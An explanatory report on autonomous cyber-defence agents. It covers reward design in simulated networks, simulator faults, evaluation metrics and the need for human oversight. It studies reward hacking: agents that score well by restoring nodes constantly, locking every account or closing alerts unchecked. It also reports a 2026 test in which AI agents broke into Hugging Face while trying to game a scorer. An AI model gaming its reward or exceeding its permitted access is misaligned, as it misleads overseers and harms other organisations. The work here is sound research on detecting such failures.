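# Human oversight and validation of autonomous cyber-defence agents

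## What is an autonomous security agent, and what is it trained to do?

An autonomous security agent is software that observes a computer network and chooses defensive actions itself, such as isolating a computer or disabling an account. Autonomous cyber defence (ACD) is the use of such agents to detect attacks and respond to them without a person ordering each step. In *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a joint study by Georgetown University and the Alan Turing Institute, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) found that the term meant markedly different things to different people. Their literature review also found five times as many applications of trial-and-error machine learning to detecting attacks as to responding to them.

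The malware HermeticWiper is one example of why response matters. It deletes the software a computer needs to start, and Russia released it in Ukraine the evening before the invasion of February 2022. Engineers analysed it and supplied signatures for recognising it within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month into the war.

In most sizeable organisations, a security operations centre (SOC) monitors the organisation's systems and responds to attacks. Its analysts read alerts and identify threats, and its engineers maintain the detection tools. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes analysts who receive more alerts than they can handle, many of them false, and who risk overlooking a real attack while they check the false ones. An agent appeals mainly because it works at machine speed and does not tire. But an agent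 that can cut off an infected server can cut off a healthy one just as fast. The subject therefore raises two main questions, whether the agent pursues the right goal and who can stop it when it does not.

### From alert to recovery

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a network of 37 virtual machines. The network belongs to a fictional organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and stores salaries. An automated attacker starts on a machine named "flightlogs", which the defender can neither see nor act on. In one version of the test, the attacker tries to reach the payroll machine, which takes about two hours if nobody defends the network. Meanwhile, simulated staff exchange emails, open files and use remote desktops, and some of this ordinary activity also looks suspicious.

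For the defender, the incident begins with an alert. Monitoring software compares each machine's logs with a library of rules and reports a match, for instance when someone seems to be guessing passwords on a file server. The alert may be false. When Nyberg and colleagues ran the network with no attacker, the chance of a false alert for any given attack step was 1.7% per time step without the simulated staff and 3.3% with them.

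The next step is containment, in which the defender can block traffic between the file server and the other parts of the network, or power the server off. Either way, some staff lose access to their files. In the recovery step that follows, someone restores the machine to a clean state and puts it back into service. The defenders in this test could not restore machines, but many simulated networks include that action. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) lists agent actions for detection (setting up decoy machines), response (adding firewall rules, blocking addresses, isolating hosts) and recovery (returning machines to their original state).

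A fixed script handles the alert by following a prewritten rule. The script in this test applied the matching defence to a machine whenever an alert pointed to an attack on it, so it responded to false alarms the same way as to real ones. An advisory tool explains the alert, may gather related log entries, and recommends isolating the file server, but nothing on the network changes until an analyst acts.

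An autonomous agent makes that decision itself. The agents in this test received new alerts every 30 seconds, combined them with what the system had already recorded about the machines and their connections, and chose to take one action or wait. Unlike the script, they could also isolate a machine because of an alert on a neighbouring one.

Like a script, the trained agents always took the same action when given the same record of events. But nobody wrote the rule they followed, and Nyberg and colleagues say that they cannot directly interpret the behaviour the agents learned in training.

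Autonomy also comes in degrees. With a human in the loop, the agent waits for a person to approve its chosen action. If the human is instead on the loop, the agent acts at once while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. An agent's autonomy level (how independently it may act) can differ between kinds of action, so the same agent might have a human in the loop for shutting down a server and on the loop for blocking an address. One requirement that Lohn and colleagues drew from their interviews with experts was that operators be able to redirect or terminate the agent.

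### Learning to defend by trial and error

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, which in network defence is usually a short list of numbers, such as one bit per computer showing whether the monitoring tools have detected a compromise. It picks an action from a fixed set, then receives a new observation and a reward that scores the result. The policy is the learned rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes, and training adjusts it to increase the rewards.

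The agent maximises a sum over the future, so an action that costs something now can pay for itself later. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, give the standard form:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

Here each r is the reward at one step, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. Only the next reward matters when γ = 0, while a reward a hundred steps away counts as much as the next one when γ = 1. Attackers and users behave differently from run to run, so the agent is trained to maximise the expected value of the sum.

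Hicks and colleagues offer a sample set of rewards: −2 when a computer is compromised, −1 for restoring one, and +0.1 for not intervening. Suppose an attacker holds one computer, the −2 recurs at every step, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and only three steps count. Leaving the attacker alone earns −1.9 a step, or about −5.1 in total after discounting. Restoring the computer at once earns −1 and then +0.1 twice, or about −0.8, provided the attacker stays out, so the agent learns to restore. If the penalty for restoring were 10 instead of 1, restoring would earn about −9.8, and the same training would produce an agent that leaves the attacker in place.

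Someone has to choose those numbers. For the 37-machine network, an outside party rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Powering a machine off reduced the defender's reward by that machine's availability rating at every time step from then on, and isolating it reduced the reward by half as much. The reward therefore reflects the needs of staff who use the payroll machine only through that machine's availability rating. If the numbers are badly chosen, an agent can earn a high reward without achieving the goal the reward was meant to represent, which researchers call reward hacking.

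### Two cyber gyms

Learning in this way requires many mistakes. Oesch and colleagues say it takes thousands to millions of rounds, each of which starts from a known state and ends with a reset. No organisation could allow that on its live network, so researchers train and test defence agents in a simulated network called a cyber gym. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes simulated networks, which exist only as code that moves between a finite number of states, from emulated ones, which consist of virtual machines. Training in a simple simulation takes fewer resources, but it widens the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulated network and the real one, which can make a trained agent fail after deployment.

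In a gym, the blue agent is the defender, the red agent is the attacker, and green agents represent ordinary users. Green agents are easy to leave out, but Hicks and colleagues warn against it because a blue agent trained without them may learn a defence that works against attackers but badly disrupts normal traffic.

Much of the evidence on rewards comes from two gyms. The more abstract one, Yawning Titan, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, represents a network as a graph. The blue agent, which defends the network, tries to keep the number of compromised nodes down. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) use a line of 2 to 50 nodes, which the attacking red agent always enters at the same place. The blue agent observes which nodes connect to which, how vulnerable each one is and whether it is compromised. It can scan the network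 or restore a node, and in an extended version it can place a decoy. The red agent attacks on 90% of its turns and does nothing on the rest, and its attacks never fail. An episode lasts 100 steps.

CAGE 2 comes from the second Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation challenge, a competition that used CybORG, a simulator from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Its standard version has 13 hosts in three subnets:

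- a user subnet with five hosts, where the attack begins
- an enterprise subnet with three hosts and a separate one for the defender
- an operational subnet with four hosts, among them the server that the attacker wants to disrupt

Firewalls separate the subnets, so the attacker has to work its way through them. The blue agent sees 52 bits, four for each host. It has six kinds of action (sleep, monitor, analyse, remove, restore and decoy), which make 145 actions when counting each combination of type and target separately. Lohn and colleagues counted 158 in the competition version and note that the winning entry considered only 36 of them.

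Oesch and colleagues found that, by default, CAGE 2 lets the blue (defending) agent see everything the red (attacking) agent does, which makes defence easier. They thought it more realistic for a defender to notice a newly added user account half the time and a newly added process 15% of the time, and they warn that an agent trained on the wrong detection rates may fail in a real network. A good score in either gym is best treated as evidence of how well an agent learns under known conditions.

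### Agents built on language models

Most of the agents that companies now sell to SOCs come from a different line of research, which uses a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text as the planner. The model reads an alert, calls tools to search logs or look up an address, tracks the intermediate results and decides what to do next. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes one system that follows response playbooks written in ordinary language and branches according to what it finds.

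A language-model agent gets its goals from its instructions and the model's general training, often without any reward specific to the organisation. An RL defender's objective is written down as numbers, which an outsider can read and dispute. A language-model agent may have only a prompt telling it to contain threats and avoid disruption. The model has to interpret those words for the company's current situation, and it may not know enough to do so. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organisations, who complained that the models lacked context and organisation-specific knowledge. They liked the models for reports and summaries, but most rejected them for detection and incident analysis. The interviews began in January 2025, so some of these opinions concern models that newer ones have since surpassed.

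A language model can perform well in a gym without special training. The same survey reports that a defender built purely on a language model matched the strongest RL agent submitted to CAGE 2 without any retraining, and that other teams have combined the two methods. For real incident response, however, *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites a finding that language models without structured reasoning and tools struggle with complex incidents and depend on people.

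### What is in use in 2026

AI is common in SOCs, but AI that acts alone seems to be rare. In the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), with 444 respondents, 79% said they used AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% without one. The question covered every kind of AI tool, so the figures don't measure autonomous response.

The data on agents themselves are worse. Dropzone AI, which sells them, cites a 2026 estimate by the analyst firm Gartner, which calls AI agents for SOCs "embryonic" and puts their market penetration at 1% to 5%, compared with 20% to 50% for AI assistants inside existing products. A promotional page, MSSP Alert's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025*, quotes an earlier Gartner survey in which 42% of security leaders said their organisations were piloting or using AI agents for detection and response. Both agent figures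 could be right if most of the 42% were pilots, or if respondents counted assistants as agents. Neither shows how many agents are allowed to isolate a machine without human approval.

RL defenders are further from use. Lohn and colleagues found none in operation in 2023, and Oesch and colleagues wrote a year later that autonomous agents were still not used in practice. Researchers have since moved some out of pure simulation. Hicks and colleagues mention a British programme that had some success transferring an agent from a simulator to a real system after significant engineering effort. The 37-machine test is the most informative recent case, because the earlier realistic tests that Nyberg and colleagues found all used fewer than ten hosts. In the 37-machine test, they compared two RL agents with the fixed script, with doing nothing, and with five people experienced in log analysis. The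 table gives the average cost of a two-hour attack with simulated staff present; lower is better.

| Defender | Attacker on the fastest path to payroll | Attacker that explores widely |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed script | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| RL agent trained on error-free alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| RL agent trained on partly wrong alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

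The RL agent that had seen wrong alerts in training did better than the script against both attackers, while the other RL agent did worse than the script. Against the attacker that targeted payroll, every automated defender did worse than no defence, because isolating and shutting down machines did more damage than the attack. People did about as well as no defence. The attacker did somewhat more damage against them than against the better RL agent (2,141 against 1,655), but their countermeasures did about a fifth as much damage as the agent's. Five people are too few for a firm comparison, and the ranking depends on how heavily the cost function weighs availability. Nyberg and colleagues call their approach "far from being practical" for a real organisation, mainly because false alerts disrupt it so easily, and add that a single cost figure may not capture what users and operators need.

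## How can an agent earn its reward and still fail the organisation?

An agent whose only goal is to keep malware off every system could achieve it by turning all the systems off, but the organisation could then no longer work. Lohn and colleagues use this hypothetical example to show what can happen when an agent's goal is incomplete.

An agent can learn reward hacking without any intention to deceive, because training favours whatever earns more reward. Hicks and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a metric stops being a reliable measure once it becomes the target of optimisation. They therefore object to judging agents by average reward alone, which shows only how well an agent has learned to maximise that reward.

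When the reward is wrong, an agent can earn an excellent score and still fail the organisation. Bad results can also have other causes. The RL agents in the 37-machine test disrupted the network badly, but their scores reflected the disruption.

### Working through the CAGE 2 reward

The reward in CAGE 2, the simulated network of 13 hosts, is simple enough to check by hand. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) gives the defender's reward at each time step as:

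R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − b − 10i

Here the attacker has root access (full administrative control) on h ordinary hosts and s servers. The variable b is 1 if the defender restores a machine during the step, and i is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. Each is otherwise 0.

The formula subtracts 1 from h because the attacker always keeps a foothold on one machine in the user subnet. The defender cannot restore that machine. According to *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this restriction prevents trivial defence strategies. The defender gets the best possible score, 0, if the attacker never gains root access anywhere else and the defender never restores anything.

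Each coefficient works as a price:

| Event | Points lost | Equivalent number of restores |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls one more ordinary host for one step | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Attacker controls a server for one step | 1 | 1 |
| Defender restores any machine | 1 | 1 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 | 10 |

Suppose the attacker takes over a user's computer. The defender loses 0.1 points for each step the computer stays compromised, or 1 point for restoring it. If the attacker doesn't spread and later rewards count in full, restoring the computer gives the defender a higher score only if it would otherwise stay compromised for more than ten steps. For a server, the threshold is one step.

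Discounting makes restoring less attractive. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value Bates and colleagues used in training, restoring the user's computer would be worthwhile only if it would otherwise stay compromised for at least 11 steps. With a factor of 0.9, restoring it would never be worthwhile, because the discounted penalties for leaving it alone add up to less than the penalty of 1 for restoring it, however long the attacker stays. A designer who changed only the discount factor, perhaps to make training more stable, would also change the agent's policy on infected computers.

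Because the attacker can spread, an agent in the full simulation may learn to restore much sooner than the ten-step rule suggests. Restoring a user's computer carries a 1-point penalty, but it saves 2 points if it keeps the attacker off a server for two steps. It is also worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a single disruption to the operational server by more than a tenth. This incentive depends on how the simulated attacker moves. One of the two attackers supplied with CAGE 2 takes the shortest path to the operational server, so an agent trained against it has little reason to clean a computer that is not on that path.

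It is also unclear how long ten steps would last in a real office. RL usually treats every step as equally long, but Hicks and colleagues note that real defensive actions can take seconds, minutes or longer. Ten steps would take five minutes at one decision every 30 seconds, as in the 37-machine test, but ten hours at one decision an hour.

### Arbitrary exchange rates

In CAGE 2, an agent receives the same penalty for restoring the operational server as for restoring a user's computer. Few organisations would agree with that weighting, because rebuilding one employee's laptop might delay that employee's work, while taking the operational server out of service could stop everyone's. Hicks and colleagues give this pair as an example of how a reward can unintentionally treat very different situations as equivalent.

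Bates and colleagues list some terms of the reward function published with Yawning Titan, the more abstract of the two gyms. The agent loses 1 point for restoring a node, 10 for isolating one and 8 for adding a deceptive node, and it gains 0.5 for doing nothing. It also loses 1 point for each compromised node, but only once the attacker holds more than 30% of the network. Under these terms alone, a defender of 50 nodes could let the attacker keep 15 of them, do nothing, and gain half a point at every step. The full function has further terms and caveats, so a trained agent might not settle on that policy. Bates and colleagues describe the values as arbitrary and say that nobody gives a clear justification for their size.

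An organisation cannot avoid weighing attacks against outages. If it shuts down a server to stop an attack, it has decided that the attack was worse than the outage, even if nobody wrote down a number. A manager makes this decision about one server on one day, with some idea of who is using it, whereas the reward fixes the same trade-off for every server and every day of the simulation. Training then pushes the agent to exploit that trade-off. If the penalty for isolation is slightly too low, the agent learns to isolate machines across the whole network whenever doing so earns a slightly higher reward.

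Simpler rewards contain fewer values that can be set wrongly, but they leave more out. Bates and colleagues tested whether simpler rewards also produce better defenders.

### Assets and harms with no price

The CAGE 2 formula penalises the defender for machines on which the attacker has root access. It has no separate penalty for ordinary user access, although on a real network that may be enough to read the user's email and shared files, and it has no penalty for stolen data. If an attacker controlled a server for one step, the defender would lose 1 point, even if the attacker copied the customer database in that step and the organisation suffered the consequences long afterwards.

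An agent will protect an asset missing from the reward formula only by accident. Restoring the asset deducts 1 point and avoids no penalty for the asset itself, so unless the attacker would spread from it, restoring it only lowers the agent's reward. The original CAGE 2 does not have a gap this crude, but Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, deliberately created one by adding important servers and leaving them out of the reward, to study how to correct an agent afterwards.

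The same kind of gap could arise by accident. Security teams may not know every system on their network, and the person who writes the reward may not know which old server the finance department depends on at the end of the quarter. A defender trained with that server missing from the reward could score close to 0 while the attacker held the server for the entire episode. The score would not reveal the problem, because the server is missing from both training and evaluation.

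Adding a reward term for each forgotten asset fixes the omission, but each new term must be weighted against the others. Someone has to decide, for example, how many minutes of downtime on the finance server equal one infected laptop. Lohn and colleagues describe a related tension in the scope of the goal. Too narrow a goal leaves the agent little room to discover new strategies, which is part of the reason for using RL, but with too much freedom the agent may behave in ways its designers never intended.

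### Disruption that costs nothing

An agent that turns everything off can look successful in a simulation with no users who need the computers. Adding simulated users can correct this, but only if the reward also falls when they cannot work.

CAGE 2 penalises disruption caused by the defender only by deducting 1 point for a restore. An experiment by Bates and colleagues in Yawning Titan had no such penalty. The agents earned 1 point for each step that ended with no compromised node and nothing for anything else. When the attacker always moved first, the trained agents restored a node on all 100 steps of the episode and earned the full 100 points. Constant restoring was a good strategy in the simulation because there were no users to lose service, but on a real network, a machine restored at every step would be useless to its owner.

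CAGE 4, a later challenge in the same series, includes users and penalises the defender when those users cannot reach what they need. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains that the penalty applies whether the attacker caused the disruption or the defender did, by blocking a network or restoring a host. Users also create risk, because each has a small chance of falling for a phishing message and giving the attacker access to a random host. The defender therefore has to preserve users' access while guarding against the risk they create.

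Adding simulated users to the network is an improvement, but how much it helps depends on how closely their work resembles the organisation's own. If simulated employees open files at a steady rate all day, the agent will learn to treat a ten-minute outage as equally harmful at any hour, even though it is much worse during a product launch or a hospital shift change. Hicks and colleagues recommend using real logs or statistical models of network activity where possible, and they want the simulated users to produce harmless but unusual activity that makes detection harder.

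### Quirks of the simulator

An agent can also learn from faults in the simulator. Even when the designer has chosen the right goal and sensible reward values, the program that calculates the reward doesn't always apply them correctly. Hicks and colleagues warn that what an agent learns from such faults may fail on a real network.

*CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) reports several faults of this kind in CAGE 2. The penalty for a compromised host was supposed to apply however the attacker got in, but only certain exploits triggered it reliably. Some decoys did not work as intended, and on some hosts the defender's observations often missed an attack. A defender could have learned to ignore an attack because the program failed to penalise it. Emerson and colleagues think the faults probably influenced the strategies of trained agents, but they do not measure by how much.

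The history of the competition is consistent with that suspicion. Its organisers fixed two faults in August 2022, after the deadline for entries. One had made an exploit fail on two user hosts, and the other had made it look, in the first observation, as if the attacker had already scanned every host. According to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023), the winning agent got its best scores on the version that still had both faults. This does not prove that the agent exploited them, because it had trained on that version and learned policies often get worse after any change to their environment.

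The order of turns can hide attacks even when the code works as intended. Most gyms let one side act and then the other, and calculate the reward at the end of the step. If the attacker moves first, it can take over a node that the defender cleans before anything records the compromise. Yawning Titan agents that restored a node at every step earned a perfect 100 points this way, yet the attacker held an average of 0.9 nodes per step before the restore. No defender could have done better with that order of turns, but an organisation reading the reward would have concluded that nobody ever got in. On a real network, even a short intrusion may be enough to steal a password.

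The fixed length of an episode causes a similar problem. In a run of 100 steps, an attacker who appears on a user's computer at step 95 can reduce the agent's score by at most about half a point by staying there, so the agent has no reason to restore the computer unless the attacker is about to reach something valuable. Real intruders may wait for months or years before they act. Hicks and colleagues say that short episodes bias agents towards quick wins and prevent them from learning about consequences that come after the episode ends.

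CAGE 4 provides the most detailed evidence that a score can fail to reflect what happens on the network. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited the simulator and the two defenders that researchers most often use for comparison, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. If an agent receives an order while it is still busy with an earlier action, the simulator discards the order without reporting an error. If the discarded order was a restore, the simulator still deducts 1 point from the team's score. The challenge's published reward tables do not list this deduction, and the documented observations do not show whether an agent is busy.

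Both defenders avoid most of the problem because their own code checks whether an agent is free. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check in H-MARL Expert, its score fell by 146 points per episode, which more than doubled its losses. The actions it carried out on the network were the same at every step with or without the check, so the entire difference came from penalties for restores that never happened.

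The same charge can make a more effective defender score lower. Rice and colleagues had a hand-written rule make some of KEEP's decisions. By KEEP's own standard for a justified restore, the rule was correct 65.2% of the time, compared with 45.6% for KEEP, and it also recovered more. But when the rule sent orders without waiting for the agents to be free, it scored 333 points lower than KEEP, almost entirely because of the charge. When it waited, the difference in scores was too small to distinguish from chance.

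The quirk also affects learning. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with and without its check, in four matched pairs of runs. In all four pairs, the version without the check was ahead after 100 rounds of updates but behind from 200 onwards. It trailed by between 63 and 460 points when both versions were scored with the check on. The published training recipe does not mention how to treat a busy agent, but this small choice changed the defender that training produced.

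These results concern one simulator and do not show that either defender is unsafe, but they weaken the common assumption that higher reward means a more effective policy. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* makes this assumption about agents that consistently earn more reward in CAGE 2. It would hold if the reward measured only the state of the network and the useful work of defending it. In CAGE 4, however, about 41% of KEEP's total loss comes from penalties for restores, and the penalty is the same whether or not the restore runs.

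### Priorities that change after training

A reward that is accurate when training begins can be wrong a month later. For most of the month, a company might reasonably rate the availability of its payroll server as a low priority, because few people would notice an outage. On the day before salaries are due, that server may be the one the company most needs to keep running. The agent will still act on the old rating unless someone has built the payroll calendar into its training or adjusted the policy after training.

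The right trade-off between containing an intrusion and keeping services running can also change during an attack. Mujtaba and colleagues describe an agent that leaves a compromised machine running to avoid downtime for its users, which increases the risk of a data leak. Isolating or rebuilding the machine limits the intrusion but interrupts legitimate work. An online shop might prefer to stay open while the intruder has reached only a test server, but accept an interruption once customer records are at risk. With a single fixed reward, designers have to decide on the trade-off for both cases in advance.

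CAGE 4 includes some change of this kind. Its episodes move through a planning phase and two missions, with different restrictions on which parts of the network may communicate. The defender must block the connections each phase forbids while keeping the necessary services available. But the designers knew about all three phases when they built the simulation, so an agent can learn what each one requires. An agent has no such preparation when its organisation buys a competitor, moves its email to another provider or receives a court order to preserve evidence.

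Changes to the computer network can create the same gap. Lohn and colleagues reported in 2023 that there was no clear method for adding devices to a trained agent's responsibilities, or removing them, because the structure of its neural network fixed the list of devices in advance. A server installed after training would be missing from the agent's observations, actions and reward. Hicks and colleagues describe newer designs that process each machine separately and work better across computer networks of different shapes. These designs can let an agent observe and act on the new server, but someone still has to specify how much the server matters.

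### Targets in a working SOC

Even when a SOC's agents have no reward formula, their managers track metrics. Response time and tickets closed are obvious choices because a ticketing system records both. Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive in a day and two of them belong to a real attack. An agent that closed every alert as a false positive within a second would miss the attack, but it would be right 99.8% of the time, have an excellent response time and clear the whole queue.

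Goodhart's law can apply even if the agent is not trained on these figures. A company may choose one product over another because it closes tickets faster, or keep rewriting an agent's instructions until the average response time falls. Both practices favour agents that score well on the chosen measure, regardless of how well they do the rest of the job.

A target for fast containment encourages the opposite mistake of isolating a machine before checking whether the alert is real. The fixed script in the 37-machine test would have done well on response time, yet it did the organisation more harm than doing nothing. Response time is still worth measuring because a slow response to a real attack can be disastrous, but it is misleading unless the organisation also counts missed attacks and needless isolations.

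The best-known recent case of language-model agents pursuing a score comes from a test of attackers rather than defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test's scorer worked, and that at least 30% of the tasks were impossible by the required method. EHO Musings' *Alignment and Reward Hacking (OpenAI/HuggingFace)* (2026), a commentary on the OpenAI and METR reports, notes that the scorer did not run the check the agents were trying to satisfy, so their efforts gained them nothing.

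The case shows that a language-model agent can pursue its own idea of what earns a good mark, even when that idea is wrong, though it doesn't show that a defensive agent would break into another company. EHO Musings puts much of the blame on a test in which admitting failure appeared to earn nothing. A SOC that counts only closed tickets gives an agent a similar reason to close a ticket it cannot resolve and should pass to an analyst.

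### Automated responses that stopped real services

Organisations already use playbooks (prewritten response procedures) to isolate machines or restore them from a clean image without human involvement. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned its response policy through reinforcement learning. The known cases of large-scale harm from automated security software therefore involve rules and updates.

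One of the clearest examples of a defensive action causing harm is an update from the antivirus company McAfee on 21 April 2010. It wrongly identified svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run, as a virus. On many computers running Windows XP, the antivirus software automatically removed or quarantined the file, and the computers lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. The software responded to the detection as designed, but the rule for recognising the virus was faulty.

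The much larger CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 is weaker evidence about automated response. A faulty update to the company's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The software crashed while processing the update, not while responding to a suspected attack, so the case concerns how companies test and release software with deep access to the operating system.

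Neither failure involved a learned agent or reward hacking, and neither shows how often an RL defender would lock people out. The McAfee case shows how quickly a mistaken defensive decision can spread when every computer receives the same rule and nobody has to approve the action. Copies of a trained agent would also share their mistakes if they all used the same policy. The error would probably be harder to find, because a learned policy has no written rule like the faulty one McAfee's engineers could look up and withdraw.

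## How can one test whether an agent serves the goal or only the reward?

Testers have to judge a learned policy by its results. Most researchers in autonomous cyber defence run the trained agent through many simulated attacks and average its total reward across them. This average cannot show whether the reward formula was right, because any mistake in the formula affects the test in the same way as the training.

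McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply RL with neural networks to security. They describe a defender that locks every account because of a badly chosen reward. If the reward penalises only stolen accounts, that agent earns a perfect reward in both training and testing, while nobody in the organisation can log in. More testing would make the average reward more precise but would not expose the problem.

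Average reward also cannot be used to choose between rewards, because each has its own scale. In Yawning Titan, the gym that represents a network as a graph, Bates and colleagues found that agents trained with one reward averaged 80 points an episode, while those trained with another averaged −493. One cannot tell from this gap which group defended better, since the first reward can never fall below −100 and the second can never rise above 0.

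Another of their rewards deducted a point only when the attacker held every node. Agents trained with it averaged 0.0, the best possible score, while the attacker held an average of 9.3 nodes in networks that averaged about 17. The rewards and node counts may come from different episodes, because the agents that scored −493 lost more points than their node count would allow. Even so, an agent could in principle earn the best possible score under this reward by keeping a single node clean.

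### Counting compromised machines directly

Bates and colleagues therefore built a measure that ignores the reward and counts compromised nodes in the simulator. Their ground truth score includes intrusions that the defender cleans up within a step, because it uses the larger of two counts:

Score(t) = max(w, e)

Here w is the number of compromised nodes partway through step t, before the second side moves, and e is the number at the end of the step. Suppose the attacker holds two nodes and takes a third, and the defender then restores one. The score is max(3, 2) = 3, whereas counting only at the end of the step would give 2. An agent's overall score is the average over all steps, and lower is better.

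In Yawning Titan, the best possible score is easy to work out, so testers can see how far each agent is from perfect as well as which agent is better. That score is 0.9 when the attacker moves first, because the attacker strikes on 90% of its turns, and 0 when the defender moves first and can place decoys.

*Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes the score as a flat penalty of 1 for any step with a compromised node. But it reports scores as low as −26.48 per step, which a flat penalty could not produce. With the sign reversed, these scores match node counts in the 2026 paper. The 2026 paper extends the same experiments, so it is not an independent replication.

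The ground truth score doesn't depend on the reward, but it still differs from the organisational objective. It weights a payroll server and a spare laptop equally, and it leaves out staff who lose access to their machines. The Yawning Titan agents that restored a node on all 100 steps had the best possible ground truth score for their order of play. The score also requires a complete record of which nodes are compromised, which is available in a simulator but not to defenders of a real network. Bates and colleagues therefore propose the score only for training and evaluation.

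### Bad days and lucky runs

An average can hide rare disasters. If an agent lets the attacker hold one node in 950 test episodes and nine nodes in the other 50, its average is 1.4 nodes. Another agent that lets the attacker hold 1.5 nodes in every episode has a slightly worse average, but a hospital would probably prefer it.

Worst-case risk, the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes, captures this difference. It is known in finance as conditional value at risk. With 1,000 test episodes, it is the mean of the worst 50, so the two agents in the example have worst-case risks of 9 and 1.5.

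Training adds another kind of uncertainty, because an agent starts from random settings and explores partly at random, so the same code and reward produce a different agent each time. A good score from a single training run may therefore be luck. Of the 66 papers that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, 38 (57.6%) did not discuss multiple training runs or variation between them. They recommend at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis also co-wrote the review, so the criticism and much of the proposed remedy come from the same group.

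Bates and colleagues measure variation between training runs by taking each run's average reward over the last 20% of training, putting these averages on a common scale and calculating their interquartile range (the width of the middle half). A small value means that training again would probably produce a similar agent.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward gives or deducts points in only a few situations, while a dense reward does so for many states and actions. Dense rewards are popular because the agent gets feedback at almost every step. But each extra reward term adds another exchange rate like those that caused trouble in CAGE 2.

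Bates and colleagues tested five rewards in Yawning Titan on networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 nodes. For each combination of reward, network size and turn order, they trained 25 agents and tested each one for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The attacker always moved first in some experiments, and the defender did in others. In a third set, the order alternated from a random start, so the attacker sometimes got two turns in a row. Including preliminary experiments and repeats, the work took about 1,478 processor days.

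The table gives the main results, averaged over all network sizes and orders of play, for agents that could scan, restore nodes and place decoys.

| Reward | Points per step | Compromised nodes, average | Compromised nodes, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 for a clean network, −1 for a fully compromised one | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Sparse positive | +1 for a clean network | 2.69 | 2.87 |
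| Complex dense | −1 per compromised node, and charges for actions | 6.21 | 6.52 |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised node | 6.29 | 6.60 |
| Sparse negative | −1 for a fully compromised network | 10.29 | 10.90 |

The sparse negative reward did badly because it teaches the agent nothing more once the agent has learned to avoid total defeat. The sparse positive reward worked well partly because every episode starts with a clean network, so the agent can earn points from the beginning and learn which actions keep earning them. Bates and colleagues don't claim that sparse rewards would work as well in tasks where the agent starts far from its goal.

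They also checked whether the result came from the reward being positive rather than sparse. On a 10-node network, they lowered the sparse positive reward by one point, so that a clean network earned 0 and any other network −1. When the order of play was fixed, agents trained on this reward did as well as the originals or slightly better. Agents trained on a dense reward of +1 for each clean node did about as poorly as those trained on the dense negative reward. Sparsity therefore seems to matter more than the sign.

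The result for the dense negative reward is surprising. That reward is almost the same as the ground truth score with its sign reversed, and exactly the same when the defender moves first, yet agents trained on it let the attacker hold three times as many nodes as the best agents did. The algorithm probably had trouble learning from that reward, since a mismatch between the reward and the score can't explain the failure.

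A bad ground truth score therefore doesn't prove reward hacking, because the agent may just be poorly trained. If its reward is high for the reward function used, it more likely learned the wrong goal. If its reward is also low, it probably needs better training.

### Where the conclusion holds and where it does not

Bates and colleagues conclude that the two rewards for a clean network produce the best defenders regardless of the network's size, when the attacker acts or whether decoys are available. The averages in the table support this conclusion, but some of their detailed results do not.

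The clearest exception is a 50-node network in which the defender moves first and has no decoys. Defenders trained with the dense negative reward left an average of 8.30 nodes compromised, and those trained with the complex dense reward left 8.77, compared with 12.68 for the sparse positive reward and 14.31 for the positive-negative one. Because the attacker moves last in each step, the network can end a step clean only if the attacker does nothing, and the sparse rewards are too rare to learn from. Bates and colleagues had already reported in 2025 that the dense reward did better in this setting on networks of 10 nodes or more.

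Even in this case, only sparse rewards produced perfect agents. Two of the 25 agents trained with the sparse positive reward were perfect, as were three of the 25 trained with the sparse positive-negative reward. An organisation that could identify the best agent by testing might still prefer a sparse reward, but one that could train only one agent would do better with a dense reward.

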